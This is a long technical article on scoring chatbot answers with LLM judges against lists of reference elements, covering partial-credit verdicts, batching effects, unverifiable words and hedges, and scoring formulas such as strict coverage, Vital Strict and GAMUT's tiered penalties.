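The prompt leaves some overlap between "partially meets" and "contradicts". An answer "partially meets" an element if it touches on the topic but has "wrong specifics or insufficient detail", yet the prompt also lists wrong dates as contradictions. If the chatbot said that the Tarnmouth ferry stopped in March 2018, a judge could justify either label. The prompt should specify which label takes priority. "Contradicts" would be better for a wrong year, because that verdict exists to catch confident errors.

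Another way to catch errors is to list them in advance. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) uses "avoid" nuggets for information that is wrong, off-topic or otherwise undesirable, and the judge looks for them as it does for any other nugget. This removes the need for a fourth verdict, but the judge finds only the errors that somebody predicted. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading answers against lists of criteria, the judge can choose "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", so the third verdict does not indicate partial coverage.

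A "partly covered" verdict is useful only if judges apply it consistently. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests AI agents that write research reports. Three model judges labelled each grading criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and the researchers compared 3,695 decisions with human-reviewed labels. All three judges agreed better with those labels when the researchers merged "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" into "uncovered". Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed three-way grading for similar reports in *ResearchRubrics* and also found better agreement with two verdicts.

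Part of that improvement is automatic. If a person chooses "not satisfied" and the judge chooses "partially satisfied", merging the two labels turns the disagreement into an agreement, even though the judge is no more accurate. The result does show that the boundary between partial and missing is hard to draw reliably. *DRBench Pro* makes a reasonable compromise. The judge still gives all three labels, and the researchers merge them only to calculate scores, so they can go back to the finer labels later.

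With all of these scales, the judge grades each element separately, which is much more informative than a single mark for the whole answer. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about Chinese essayists, uses both kinds of grading. The judge decides yes or no whether the retrieved passages contain each required piece of evidence, and separately marks the final answer from 0 to 3. The mark reflects both missing claims and irrelevant content, so an answer that gets 2 may have either problem or both.

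### Extracted claims or the whole response?

In the coverage prompt, the judge compares the elements with extracted claims. Chen et al. and Pradeep et al. instead give the judge the whole response, which avoids the extractor's mistakes and preserves connections between sentences. Suppose a response says, "A road bridge opened nearby. Within a year the ferry had lost half its passengers because of it." An extractor might produce one claim about the bridge opening and another about the lost passengers, without connecting them. A strict judge would then correctly find that the claims do not cover the effect of the bridge, although the response does.

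When the judge works from extracted claims, it can point to the one that settles each verdict, so people can check its work quickly. A judge that reads the whole response can be checked in a similar way if it has to show where it found each element. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation*, it records supporting evidence along with each verdict. The judge in *Autorubric* writes one or two sentences citing evidence from the response. The judge in GAMUT also writes a justification, but the output format places it after the verdict. Unless the model has reasoned beforehand, it can only use the justification to defend a decision it has already made.

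In the TREC 2025 RAGTIME track, where systems write reports with citations, human assessors compared every sentence of a report with every nugget. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), 9,485 of the 24,399 sentences mentioned at least one nugget. A mention counted as coverage only if the sentence's citations supported it. A report can therefore lose coverage for poor sourcing as well as for omissions, so its score is not directly comparable with one that measures completeness alone.

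Some evidence suggests that breaking texts into small statements is not always worth the effort. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) compares three ways of finding missing information. One splits the texts into atomic statements, another turns them into questions and answers, and the third and simplest asks a language model what is missing. The simplest method did surprisingly well against the other two. But the datasets had no exact scores for how complete each response was, so the comparison could only test whether the results were consistent with rougher labels. Asking a model directly also starts without the fixed list of elements that makes two models' coverage scores comparable.

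### One element at a time or a batch?

A judge can assess each element in a separate prompt or several in one. Metropolitansky and Larson put all the elements of a sentence into one prompt, and the judge reasons about them in turn. Pradeep and colleagues include up to 10 nuggets per prompt. GAMUT puts all of a question's checks, 15.2 on average, into one prompt and instructs the judge to assess each independently. Batching saves money because the judge reads the response once per batch instead of once per element.

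When a judge scores several elements together, one verdict may affect the next. For example, an answer with an impressive opening might get the benefit of the doubt on everything that follows. Human raters are prone to this halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises their ratings of others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the halo effect, and related effects in language models, as the reason its judges assess one criterion at a time in the main experiments.

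*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that verdicts can change when a judge grades answers in batches. In one example, a pupil has to explain how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance, and correctly answers that the optimum is within the range. Qwen3-4B, a small model, marked this answer correct when it graded it alone. In random batches of 25 answers, it marked the same answer partial twice and correct once.

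Across five models of similar size, putting the same items into different batches changed 11–22% of decisions in two tasks, grading short answers and identifying harmful comments. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than with trivial prompt changes, such as rewording the instruction. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the decisions shifted in both directions, so a test of average accuracy could miss the problem. These batches contained unrelated answers by different pupils, so the results may not carry over fully to the elements of one reference answer, which belong together.

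Two studies of grading criteria are closer to element coverage. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of its two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also became more lenient, especially towards criteria early or in the middle of the list. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the effect of batching criteria depended heavily on the task. For research reports, putting four criteria in a prompt changed the six judges' overall scores by less than 2 points, although batches of three lowered some scores by 5 or 6 points. For coding tasks done by AI agents, batches of five lowered the scores of Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 by 20 to 35 points. Checking a written answer for elements is much more like grading research reports than grading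 these coding tasks.

Ardestani and colleagues tested a more extreme form of batching, in which the judge matched all the reference facts to all the response's facts in a single prompt. They compared this with filtering the response's facts down to a few likely matches for each reference fact, which the judge then checked separately. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash for both methods and measured F1, which combines precision and recall in finding true matches. On their standard sample of list questions from the QAMPARI dataset, F1 was 0.52 with the single prompt and 0.86 with separate checks. The gap was smaller on expert answers written as paragraphs, where F1 was 0.42 with the single prompt and 0.53 with separate checks.

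A common mistake with the single prompt was that the judge matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the response. The judge could make the same mistake with the coverage prompt if the grader supplies the reference answer as the context excerpt, because it might credit the response with a fact that appears only in the reference. Labeling each text clearly and requiring the judge to cite the claim that covers each element should both help.

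The results for separate checks include the benefit of the filter, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so the gap may be narrower now. Even so, separate prompts are safer for borderline elements. Every prompt opens with the same instructions and response, and Xie and Alanwar recommend caching such a shared opening, which recovers most of the savings from batching.

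## What happens to words such as "notable" and "significantly", and to hedges?

Reference answers contain words that no evidence can verify. The one about Tarnmouth states that the new bridge had "significantly" cut the ferry's passenger numbers. A fact-checker with the passenger records could confirm the cut, but not whether it was big enough to count as significant. A response that reports the cut without "significantly" loses very little information. Hedges, which are words such as "may" that weaken a writer's commitment to a statement, matter more, because a response that drops "may" presents a possibility as a fact.

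### Ignoring a word or removing an element

When only a word or two of an element is unverifiable, Metropolitansky and Larson keep the element, have the extraction model flag those words in a note, and have the judge ignore them. If the whole element is an opinion, interpretation, piece of advice or generality, the extraction model labels it as containing no verifiable information, and it is excluded from the denominator of the coverage score.

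The judge doesn't see that label, which matters only when someone calculates the score. Anyone grading responses against a reference answer can save the judge some work by removing such elements first.

Whether a word gets a note or its own element depends on how the model splits the sentence. "Iconic" has its own element in the flag example, while "notable" stays inside the element about Jane Smith. This affects only claim extractors' scores, because they lose marks for explicitly covering an unverifiable element but not for repeating an unverifiable word inside a verifiable element.

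### The CleanTech example without the rule

The four claims in the CleanTech example omit "notable", "powerful" and "significantly", and still cover three of the six verifiable elements. The table compares this result with what happens if the judge requires every word of an element, or if the grader removes any element that contains an unverifiable word. Metropolitansky and Larson don't report the last two results, but both follow from their verdicts.

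| | Element, shortened | Judge ignores the word | Judge requires the word | Grader removes the element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jane Smith is a *notable* sustainability leader. | Covered | Not covered | Removed |
| 2 | She does not work directly for a corporation. | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 3 | She has an organisation called CleanTech. | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 4 | CleanTech has *powerful* partnerships to *significantly* improve waste management. | Covered | Not covered | Removed |
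| 5 | MiniMax is a technology company. | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 6 | CleanTech has a partnership with MiniMax to *significantly* improve waste management. | Not covered | Not covered | Removed |
| | **Score** | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |

If the judge required every word, a response could triple its score by adding three words that tell the reader almost nothing. Removing the elements that contain such words would prevent this, but it would discard half the list, including the useful facts that CleanTech works with technology companies and with MiniMax in particular. Ignoring only those words keeps these facts in the score.

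### Five kinds of word

The rule suits "notable" and "significantly" fairly well. Several other kinds of word look similar but affect a sentence differently.

| Kind | Examples | What the word does |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "notable", "iconic", "insightful" | Expresses approval or importance |
| Degree | "significantly", "very" | Indicates how large or strong something is |
| Vague quantity | "many", "numerous", "frequently" | Indicates how many or how often, without a number |
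| Hedge | "may", "could", "suggests" | Weakens the writer's commitment to the statement |
| Attribution | "according to", "reported" | Assigns the statement to someone else |

Metropolitansky and Larson treat praise fairly consistently. Their guidelines for human annotators, who had to decide whether sentences contained a verifiable factual claim, require such a claim to be specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. If a sentence presents John, a company's chief executive, as a notable example of strong leadership, the only verifiable claim is that he is the chief executive. Claimify similarly drops "mind blowing" from a sentence about how fast a neutron star spins but keeps the figure of up to 600 rotations per second.

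Even so, Claimify's prompts treat some words of praise inconsistently. One prompt reduces a "pivotal role" in a project to a role, while another keeps the claim that someone's guidance was pivotal in the growth of several startups. "Most popular" counts as information. One element was that a Google policy had led to some of the company's most popular products, and the extracted claims named three products without mentioning their popularity. The judge marked the element as covered, which Metropolitansky and Larson called a mistake. "Most popular" probably differs from "notable" because popularity has an obvious measure, the number of users.

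Linguists call words such as "large" gradable, because things can be more or less large. The threshold for using them depends on what the speaker is comparing. Losing a tenth of its passengers might be a disaster for a small ferry but an ordinary bad year for an airline. Evidence can still rule out extreme cases. If a ferry lost three passengers in a year, nobody would say its passenger numbers had fallen significantly.

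The extraction prompt has no list of degree words, so the model has to generalise from the notes in the CleanTech example. When Metropolitansky and Larson checked a sample of the judge's labels, they found only one element that it had wrongly marked as not covered. The element described a question as "very interesting" and the claim described it as "interesting", which they considered a negligible difference.

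The published material has no rule for words of vague quantity, and its examples conflict. The annotation guidelines drop "numerous" from a sentence about renewable energy initiatives, and Claimify drops "frequently" from one about the limitations of AI. But the coverage prompt keeps "frequently" in its example about politicians who discuss the economy, and Claimify keeps "mostly" in a claim that trade relations have suffered. In the CleanTech example, the model omits "many" when it restates the sentence, so the word never gets a label.

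Ignoring words such as "most" and "many" is riskier than ignoring praise, because they can make a claim false. "Most" means more than half, which a count can confirm or refute. "Many" has no exact threshold, but it is clearly false if the true number is one.

Neither the extraction prompt nor the coverage prompt mentions hedges. The annotation guidelines treat the whole statement "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as unverifiable speculation, not just the word "could". Claimify likewise removes the statement that certain threatened organisms "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts". However, it keeps the statement that an explosion *can* spin a neutron star at high speed, so the verb alone doesn't determine whether a statement is verifiable. Astronomers can observe how fast neutron stars spin, but nobody can yet observe whether the organisms will survive.

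This distinction matters for medical reference answers. "This drug may cause nausea" usually describes a known side effect, which trials can confirm. A model that has learned to treat "may" as a sign of speculation could remove the statement from the list of verifiable elements, and a response that left out the warning would then not score any lower.

Attribution can make an unverifiable statement verifiable, because an element has to keep its source. For example, Claimify keeps a sentence saying that some economists expect a regulation to double production costs immediately. No one can check the prediction yet, but a fact-checker can find out whether economists made it. If the Tarnmouth reference answer had said that the mayor called the closure a sad loss, that element would have stayed in the denominator, and the chatbot would have scored 2 out of 5 (40%) instead of 50%.

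It is not always clear where an attribution ends. One sentence in Metropolitansky and Larson's data begins "According to CNN", calls solar power one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and adds that it could dominate the US electricity grid within ten years. If the forecast is CNN's, a fact-checker can look for it in CNN's reporting, but if it is the writer's own, it is speculation. Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, partly because of this ambiguity. The writer of a reference answer can avoid the problem by naming the source again for each claim attributed to it.

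"Suggests" can be both a hedge and an attribution. If a reference answer says that a review *suggests* the bridge cut passenger numbers, the judge should look for a mention of the review. But the prompt doesn't specify whether a response covers the element if it says the review *proved* the claim.

### How well people agree on what is verifiable

Metropolitansky and Larson also measured whether people agree on which sentences contain a verifiable factual claim. Three annotators, one of them an author of the study, labelled the 6,490 sentences in 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They marked whether each sentence contained at least one such claim and whether their confidence was high or low. They practised on two rounds of nine answers, discussing their disagreements after each round, then worked independently on the rest. Two people labelled every sentence in the final round.

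The study reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the final round. It was 0.86 for the 82% of final-round sentences on which both annotators had high confidence.

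These figures are easier to interpret as rates of disagreement. In the study's final sample, 63% of sentences contained a factual claim. Two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would disagree on about 47% of sentences. If the practice answers had a similar mix, an alpha of 0.72 means the annotators disagreed on roughly 13% of sentences, and 0.44 means roughly 26%. By the same estimate, when at least one annotator was unsure, the two disagreed around 40% of the time, which is close to chance.

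The improvement between rounds suggests that what counts as verifiable is partly a convention that people learn by discussing cases. Two graders who skip that discussion will probably have agreement closer to that of the first practice round than the last.

The annotators judged whole sentences, and a sentence counted as verifiable if it contained at least one checkable fact. The study did not measure whether people agree on which *word* in an element is unverifiable, which is the decision that the notes record. In a rough comparison between people and the model, GPT-4o's element labels matched the annotators' judgments of whether a sentence contained anything verifiable for 81% of sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson used only these matching sentences to compare claim extractors by element, so their results leave out many of the sentences whose verifiability was in dispute.

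### Where ignoring a word goes wrong

In a report of a clinical trial, "significantly" usually means that a difference passed a statistical test, which a fact-checker can look up. Suppose the reference answer says that a drug significantly lowered blood pressure compared with a placebo. If the extraction model labels "significantly" as unverifiable, the judge could give full credit to a response saying that the drug lowered blood pressure "but not significantly", even though that contradicts the trial's main finding. The published prompt makes this mistake more likely because its CleanTech example labels the word as unverifiable. Anyone grading scientific answers should add an example of the statistical sense to the prompt.

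The everyday sense of "significantly" can also cause trouble. If the judge ignores the word, a response saying that the bridge *slightly* reduced the ferry's passenger numbers counts as covering the Tarnmouth element, although a slight reduction would hardly explain why the ferry closed. A better rule would let a response omit an unverifiable word but not replace it with its opposite.

The writer of the reference answer can often solve this by replacing the vague word with the specific fact it stands for. "Notable" might mean that Jane Smith has won a national prize, and "significantly" might mean that the ferry lost 60% of its passengers. Both facts are verifiable, but a response then has to mention the prize or the percentage to get full credit. The writer should therefore add such facts only if a complete answer needs them, and otherwise leave the vague word for the judge to ignore.

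Advice is a more serious problem because the rule removes the entire element. Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines exclude recommendations, such as to show appreciation to friends. This makes sense for fact-checkers, who can't show that advice is true or false. But "call an ambulance" may be the most important sentence in a reference answer about chest pain, and under this rule a response could omit it without losing credit.

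In *Verifiable by Construction*, by contrast, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count recommendations as claims, because a reader can check a recommendation against the clinical guideline it comes from. They asked 14 language models 222 questions based on such guidelines and checked whether quotations from the guidelines supported the answers.

That definition suits reference answers better. The judge only has to compare two texts, so it can check whether a response advises calling an ambulance without deciding whether the advice is true. Verifiability was essential for fact-checking, but in a reference answer it mainly serves to exclude passing opinions, and a grader who wants to count advice can keep it on the list.

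Writing the advice as a reported statement, such as "the guideline recommends calling an ambulance", would also make it verifiable. But the rule on reported statements would then require the response to mention the guideline, and few people would expect an answer about an emergency to do that.

### How other graders treat hedges

A response may hedge something the reference answer states as fact, or state as fact something the reference answer hedges. The coverage prompt has no instruction for either case, but its general rule suggests how a judge would handle them. "The ferry may have stopped in March 2019" neither states nor strongly implies that the ferry stopped then, so a judge should not mark the closing date as fully covered. Conversely, "the drug causes nausea" strongly implies that the drug may cause nausea, so the judge would probably give full credit to a response that overstates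 the risk.

*An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit rules for hedges. Its judge checks responses for nuggets, and the verdicts serve as rewards for training models that search the web. A nugget gets full support only if qualifiers such as "always", "some" and "may" match perfectly. If the response states one essential fact of the nugget but hedges another, the nugget gets partial support. A second version of the prompt has no partial label, so a hedged fact gets no support. Training on these verdicts could teach a model to leave out "may" even when it has good reason to be unsure, and a coverage score would not reflect the harm.

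Perfect matching is also too strict for vague quantities. Ma and colleagues list the nugget "Some people are boycotting Starbucks because of the cups." A response that said "people" instead of "some people" would fail the test for full support, although most readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues look for overstatement. If a guideline says that doctors "may consider" a treatment and the answer says that they "should" use it, the judge records "strength inflation" and can't mark the claim as fully supported. Dropping a hedge counts as the same fault. The distinction is important in medicine, where American Heart Association guidelines, for example, use "is recommended" and "may be reasonable" to indicate different strengths of recommendation.

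Across the 14 models, the judge found strength inflation in 293 of the 7,049 claims that had a genuine quotation, or about 4%. The rate ranged from 1.7% for GPT-5.4 mini to 7.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Far more claims, 39%, added something that the quotation did not mention. These figures measure how well the quotations supported the answers, not how much of a reference answer the models covered. But they show that even recent models sometimes turn cautious medical wording into firm advice, so a coverage judge will encounter such cases.

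*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot study, also looks for statements that go beyond the source. Mohammadi gave two models reference material that often covered only some parts of a three-part question. In his scheme, a hedge does not cancel a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as a claim about X. Changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all" counts as adding an unsupported claim.

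When Mohammadi told the models to answer only from the material, they rarely invented new facts, and most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, the material said that *most* programmes require an English test score of 6.5, and the answer said that the score needed *is* 6.5. Judges differed greatly in how many of these errors they found. Claude Haiku 4.5 found an added claim in 2% of one model's answers to the covered parts and 8% of the other's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17% and 19% of the same answers.

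Mohammadi also labelled 30 parts of these answers by hand, and he too found it hard to tell overstatements from close paraphrases. On rereading, he decided that Haiku had missed three overstatements and that he himself had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. The study had only 30 test cases and one labeller, who also wrote the rules, so the exact rates aren't very reliable. The difficulty is still plausible, because an overstatement can differ from a fair paraphrase by one short word.

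Mohammadi applies the principle that a hedge does not cancel a claim, so that hedging does not excuse unsupported statements. But if a coverage judge applied the same principle, a response could earn full credit for a fact that it only described as possible.

*RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule for modifiers in general. Its judge checks whether the memories an AI assistant has retrieved contain the facts needed to answer a question. A fact counts as not covered if the memories lack one of its "key modifiers". The prompt does not define the term, and its only example contrasts "Li Ming ate xiao-long-bao" with "Li Ming ate something", where the missing information is the food itself, not a modifier. This leaves unclear whether "may" or "notable" is key. If "notable", "powerful" and "significantly"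 all counted as key, the CleanTech claims would cover only one element of six.

The table shows how each set of instructions would apply to the two kinds of mismatch.

| Judge's instructions | The reference states a fact and the response hedges it | The reference hedges and the response states a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitansky and Larson | No specific rule; probably not fully covered | No specific rule; probably fully covered |
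| Ma and colleagues, three labels | Partial support | No full support, because the qualifiers differ |
| Ma and colleagues, two labels | No support | No support |
| Zhang and colleagues | No specific rule | Not fully supported |
| Mohammadi | The response still makes the claim | The response adds an unsupported claim |
| Sheng and colleagues | Depends on whether the hedge is "key" | Depends on whether the hedge is "key" |

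For a reference answer, the most sensible approach is to treat a hedge as part of the element's content and to mark the element as partly covered when the response states the right fact with the wrong degree of certainty. The judge needs an explicit instruction to do this. If it checks only whether the element follows from the response, it will catch responses that are too cautious but miss those that are too confident, because "causes nausea" implies "may cause nausea". The instruction should allow for paraphrase, so that "can cause nausea" and "nausea is a possible side effect" both match "may cause nausea".

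## How do the verdicts become a score?

Once the judge has labelled every element, a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Different formulas can give very different scores for the same verdicts. Choosing a formula means deciding how much credit a partly covered element gets, whether some elements count more than others, whether a contradiction lowers the score more than an omission, and how to combine scores from many questions.

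The CleanTech verdicts can show the effect of each choice. The claims cover elements 1, 2 and 4 and partly cover element 6. Elements 3 and 5 are missing, and element 7 is unverifiable.

### Strict and lenient coverage

Strict scoring gives a partly covered element nothing:

strict coverage = covered elements ÷ all verifiable elements

For CleanTech this is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. Lenient scoring gives partial credit, usually half:

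lenient coverage = (covered elements + ½ × partly covered elements) ÷ all verifiable elements

With half credit, the CleanTech score becomes 3.5 ÷ 6 = 0.58. The gap between half-credit and strict scores is wider when more elements are partly covered. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) describes a response that met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three. It scored 35.7 out of 100 with half credit and would have scored 14.3 under strict scoring. Half credit is only a convention, and it gives a response that includes nearly all of an element the same credit as one that includes a small part of it.

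For the TREC 2024 track, Pradeep and colleagues calculated scores both ways but chose a strict score as the main measure. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the organisers kept it in 2025 because they had found it best suited to evaluating responses. Strict scoring removes the need to distinguish "partly covered" from "missing", which judges find hard to do consistently.

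The boundary between "covered" and "partly covered" remains, and it can matter just as much. On the 36 queries with human-edited nuggets, NIST assessors marked 35.6% of nuggets as fully supported and GPT-4o marked 27.2%. Half credit for partial support would narrow the gap, to about 39% and 37%, because GPT-4o chose that label much more often. The closer totals don't mean that the assessors and GPT-4o agreed on individual nuggets.

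### The four-cell table

Because Metropolitansky and Larson also penalise extractors for stating unverifiable material, they sort every element, verifiable or not, into one of four cells.

| Cell | Elements in it | CleanTech example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Verifiable, and covered explicitly or by implication | 1, 2 and 4 |
| False negative | Verifiable, and not fully covered | 3, 5 and 6 |
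| False positive | Unverifiable, and explicitly covered | None |
| True negative | Unverifiable, and either not covered or only implied | 7 |

Element 6 is a false negative because their judge has no "partly covered" label. Three scores follow from the counts:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50

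F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67

Recall is the same as strict coverage. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average (here 0.75). If a fifth claim stated outright that CleanTech demonstrates the power of collaboration, element 7 would become a false positive, lowering precision to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and F1 to 0.60.

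This precision measures only how well the claims exclude unverifiable material, not whether they are true. CleanTech is an invented organisation, yet the claims about it have perfect precision. An extractor could add a claim that CleanTech employs 10,000 people without changing any of the three scores, because the table covers only elements of the source sentence, and none of them mentions employees. Metropolitansky and Larson catch such additions with a separate test of whether each claim follows from the source.

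Other studies define precision differently. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems remember group chats. Its judge counts the reference facts that a response recovers and any additional factual points it makes. Precision is the number of recovered facts divided by the total of both counts. A response that covered three CleanTech elements and added two further facts would have a precision of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, even if both additions were true.

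| Source | Precision is the share of | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | The response's claims that evidence supports | Claims without support |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Captured elements that are verifiable | Explicit opinions and interpretations |
| Hu and colleagues | The response's facts that match the reference | Any additional fact, true or false |

The four-cell table is of little use for grading a response once the grader has set aside the unverifiable elements. The false-positive and true-negative cells are always empty, so any response that covers at least one element has a precision of 1.00. F1 becomes 2 × coverage ÷ (1 + coverage), so a coverage of 0.50 gives an F1 of 0.67. Recall alone is clearer because F1 adds no information to it.

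### Weighting by importance

Strict and lenient coverage treat a passing detail in the reference answer as equal to its main point. The TREC tracks avoid this by separating vital nuggets from okay ones, which are worthwhile but not essential. The main measure in 2024 was Vital Strict:

Vital Strict = fully supported vital nuggets ÷ all vital nuggets

Pradeep and colleagues also defined a weighted score, in which an okay nugget counts half as much as a vital one in both the numerator and the denominator.

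Suppose the CleanTech grader marks elements 1, 3 and 4 as vital, because they cover who Jane Smith is, what she runs and what it does. It marks the other three as okay. Vital Strict is then 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The weighted score, with half credit for element 6, is (2 + ½ × 1.5) ÷ (3 + ½ × 3) = 2.75 ÷ 4.5 = 0.61.

The table shows how far the formulas' scores diverge for the answer about African rulers and the triangle trade. The scores are calculated from the full set of verdicts that Pradeep and colleagues published for the automatic list of 15 nuggets and the edited list of 18.

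| Formula | Automatic list, model judge | Edited list, human judge |
|---|---|---|
| All nuggets, strict | 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40 | 5 ÷ 18 = 0.28 |
| All nuggets, half credit | 9.5 ÷ 15 = 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Vital nuggets, strict | 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| Vital nuggets, half credit | 5.5 ÷ 9 = 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Weighted, strict | 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 | 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 |
| Weighted, half credit | 7.5 ÷ 12 = 0.63 | 0.25 |

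Half credit makes no difference on the edited list because the assessor never chose "partial support" for this answer. Counting only vital nuggets raises the strict score on the automatic list and lowers it on the edited one. The edited score falls because most of the nuggets the answer covered were about the goods and firearms that rulers received, which the assessor had labelled "okay" rather than "vital".

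Vital Strict has no value for a question without vital nuggets, since the formula would divide by zero. TREC 2026 still used strict scoring, and Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* that 2 of 25 questions in one set had no vital nuggets and counted as zeros, which capped every system's average at 23 ÷ 25 = 0.92. Leaving those questions out of the average would have been fairer.

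The choice between scoring vital nuggets and scoring all nuggets can also change a ranking. On another set of 17 questions, one of the team's systems scored higher than another on vital nuggets (0.853 to 0.824) but lower on all nuggets (0.821 to 0.862). Differences this small on 17 questions could be due to chance.

Some schemes use finer weights. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions described in *Autorubric*, gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3 and scores a response by dividing the weight of the criteria it met by the total weight. Core findings (weight 3) make up 14% of the criteria, supporting points (weight 2) 51%, and minor details (weight 1) the rest. By these figures, core findings have slightly less than a quarter of the total weight, so a response that missed all of them but met every other criterion would score about 77%.

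Jafari and colleagues weight reference facts on a continuous scale. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has a weight of zero, so missing it does not lower the score.

The TREC 2025 track added a measure of breadth that grouped nuggets by subtopic and counted a subtopic as covered if the response fully supported at least one of its nuggets. If elements 1 to 3 formed a subtopic about Jane Smith and elements 4 to 6 formed one about CleanTech's partnerships, the claims would cover both subtopics and score 100%. This measure can show that a response ignored part of a question, but it gives far too much credit for partial coverage to replace element coverage.

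Elaborate weights may not be worth the trouble. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the grading criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how the scores were weighted and combined. Neither of the two more elaborate methods improved results consistently. A grader with limited time would probably do better to improve the list of elements than to refine the weights, although marking the few elements that a complete answer must include takes little work.

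### GAMUT's tiers and penalties

In the ResearcherBench formula, a long list of minor criteria can outweigh a few important ones. Chen and colleagues prevent this in GAMUT by scoring each level of importance separately. They sort a question's checks into three tiers: Answer-Critical for content that a correct answer must contain, Valuable for content that clearly improves it, and Context for useful background. The final score gives these tiers fixed weights:

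GAMUT score = 0.6 × Answer-Critical score + 0.3 × Valuable score + 0.1 × Context score

A response that meets every Answer-Critical check and nothing else therefore scores 0.6, which Chen and colleagues intended as roughly a pass. If a question has no checks in a tier, Chen and colleagues redistribute that tier's weight over the other tiers, which avoids the problem with vital nuggets at TREC 2026.

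Within each tier, the formula gives half credit for a partly met check and a penalty of 2 for a contradicted one:

tier score = (met + ½ × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

If all six verifiable CleanTech elements were in one tier, the score would be 3.5 ÷ 6 = 0.58, the same as lenient coverage. If the claims also said that MiniMax was a supermarket chain, element 5 would change from missing to contradicted, and the score would fall to (3.5 − 2) ÷ (3 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 1.5 ÷ 7 = 0.21. Omitting two of the three covered elements instead would lower the score less, to 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25.

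Contradictions count double in the denominator as well, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. Without this adjustment, a response that contradicted every check would score −2.

The penalty also discourages guessing. If a model guesses about element 5, a correct guess raises the score from 0.58 to 0.75 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.21. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess has at least a 69% chance of being right. Under plain coverage, a wrong guess doesn't lower the score, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

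How much an error lowers the score depends on the tier of the element it affects. Suppose elements 1, 3 and 4 are Answer-Critical, 2 and 6 are Valuable, and 5 is Context. The tier scores are 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 and 0, so the GAMUT score is 0.4 + 0.225 + 0 = 0.625. Element 5 is the only check in the Context tier, so contradicting it lowers that tier's score to −1, but the final score falls by only 0.1. Contradicting element 3 instead, for example by saying that Jane Smith has no connection with CleanTech, lowers the Answer-Critical score to 0 and the final score to 0.225.

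Other penalties are milder. The study of cancer care subtracts half a criterion for an error and doesn't let a score fall below zero. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, report coverage and the share of contradicted claims separately, then combine them into a "correctness" score:

correctness = 2 × coverage × (1 − contradiction rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − contradiction rate)

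In their worked example, an answer states two of three required claims and contradicts none, which gives a coverage of 0.67 and a correctness of 0.80. As with the inflated F1 above, correctness is higher than coverage because one of the two averaged figures is 1.

The next table applies each rule to the CleanTech verdicts, first with element 5 missing and then with it contradicted.

| Scoring rule | Element 5 missing | Element 5 contradicted |
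|---|---|---|
| Strict coverage | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lenient coverage | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Half credit, penalty of ½ (cancer care) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Correctness (Dorm and Vesterbacka) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| One GAMUT tier, penalty of 2 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.21 |

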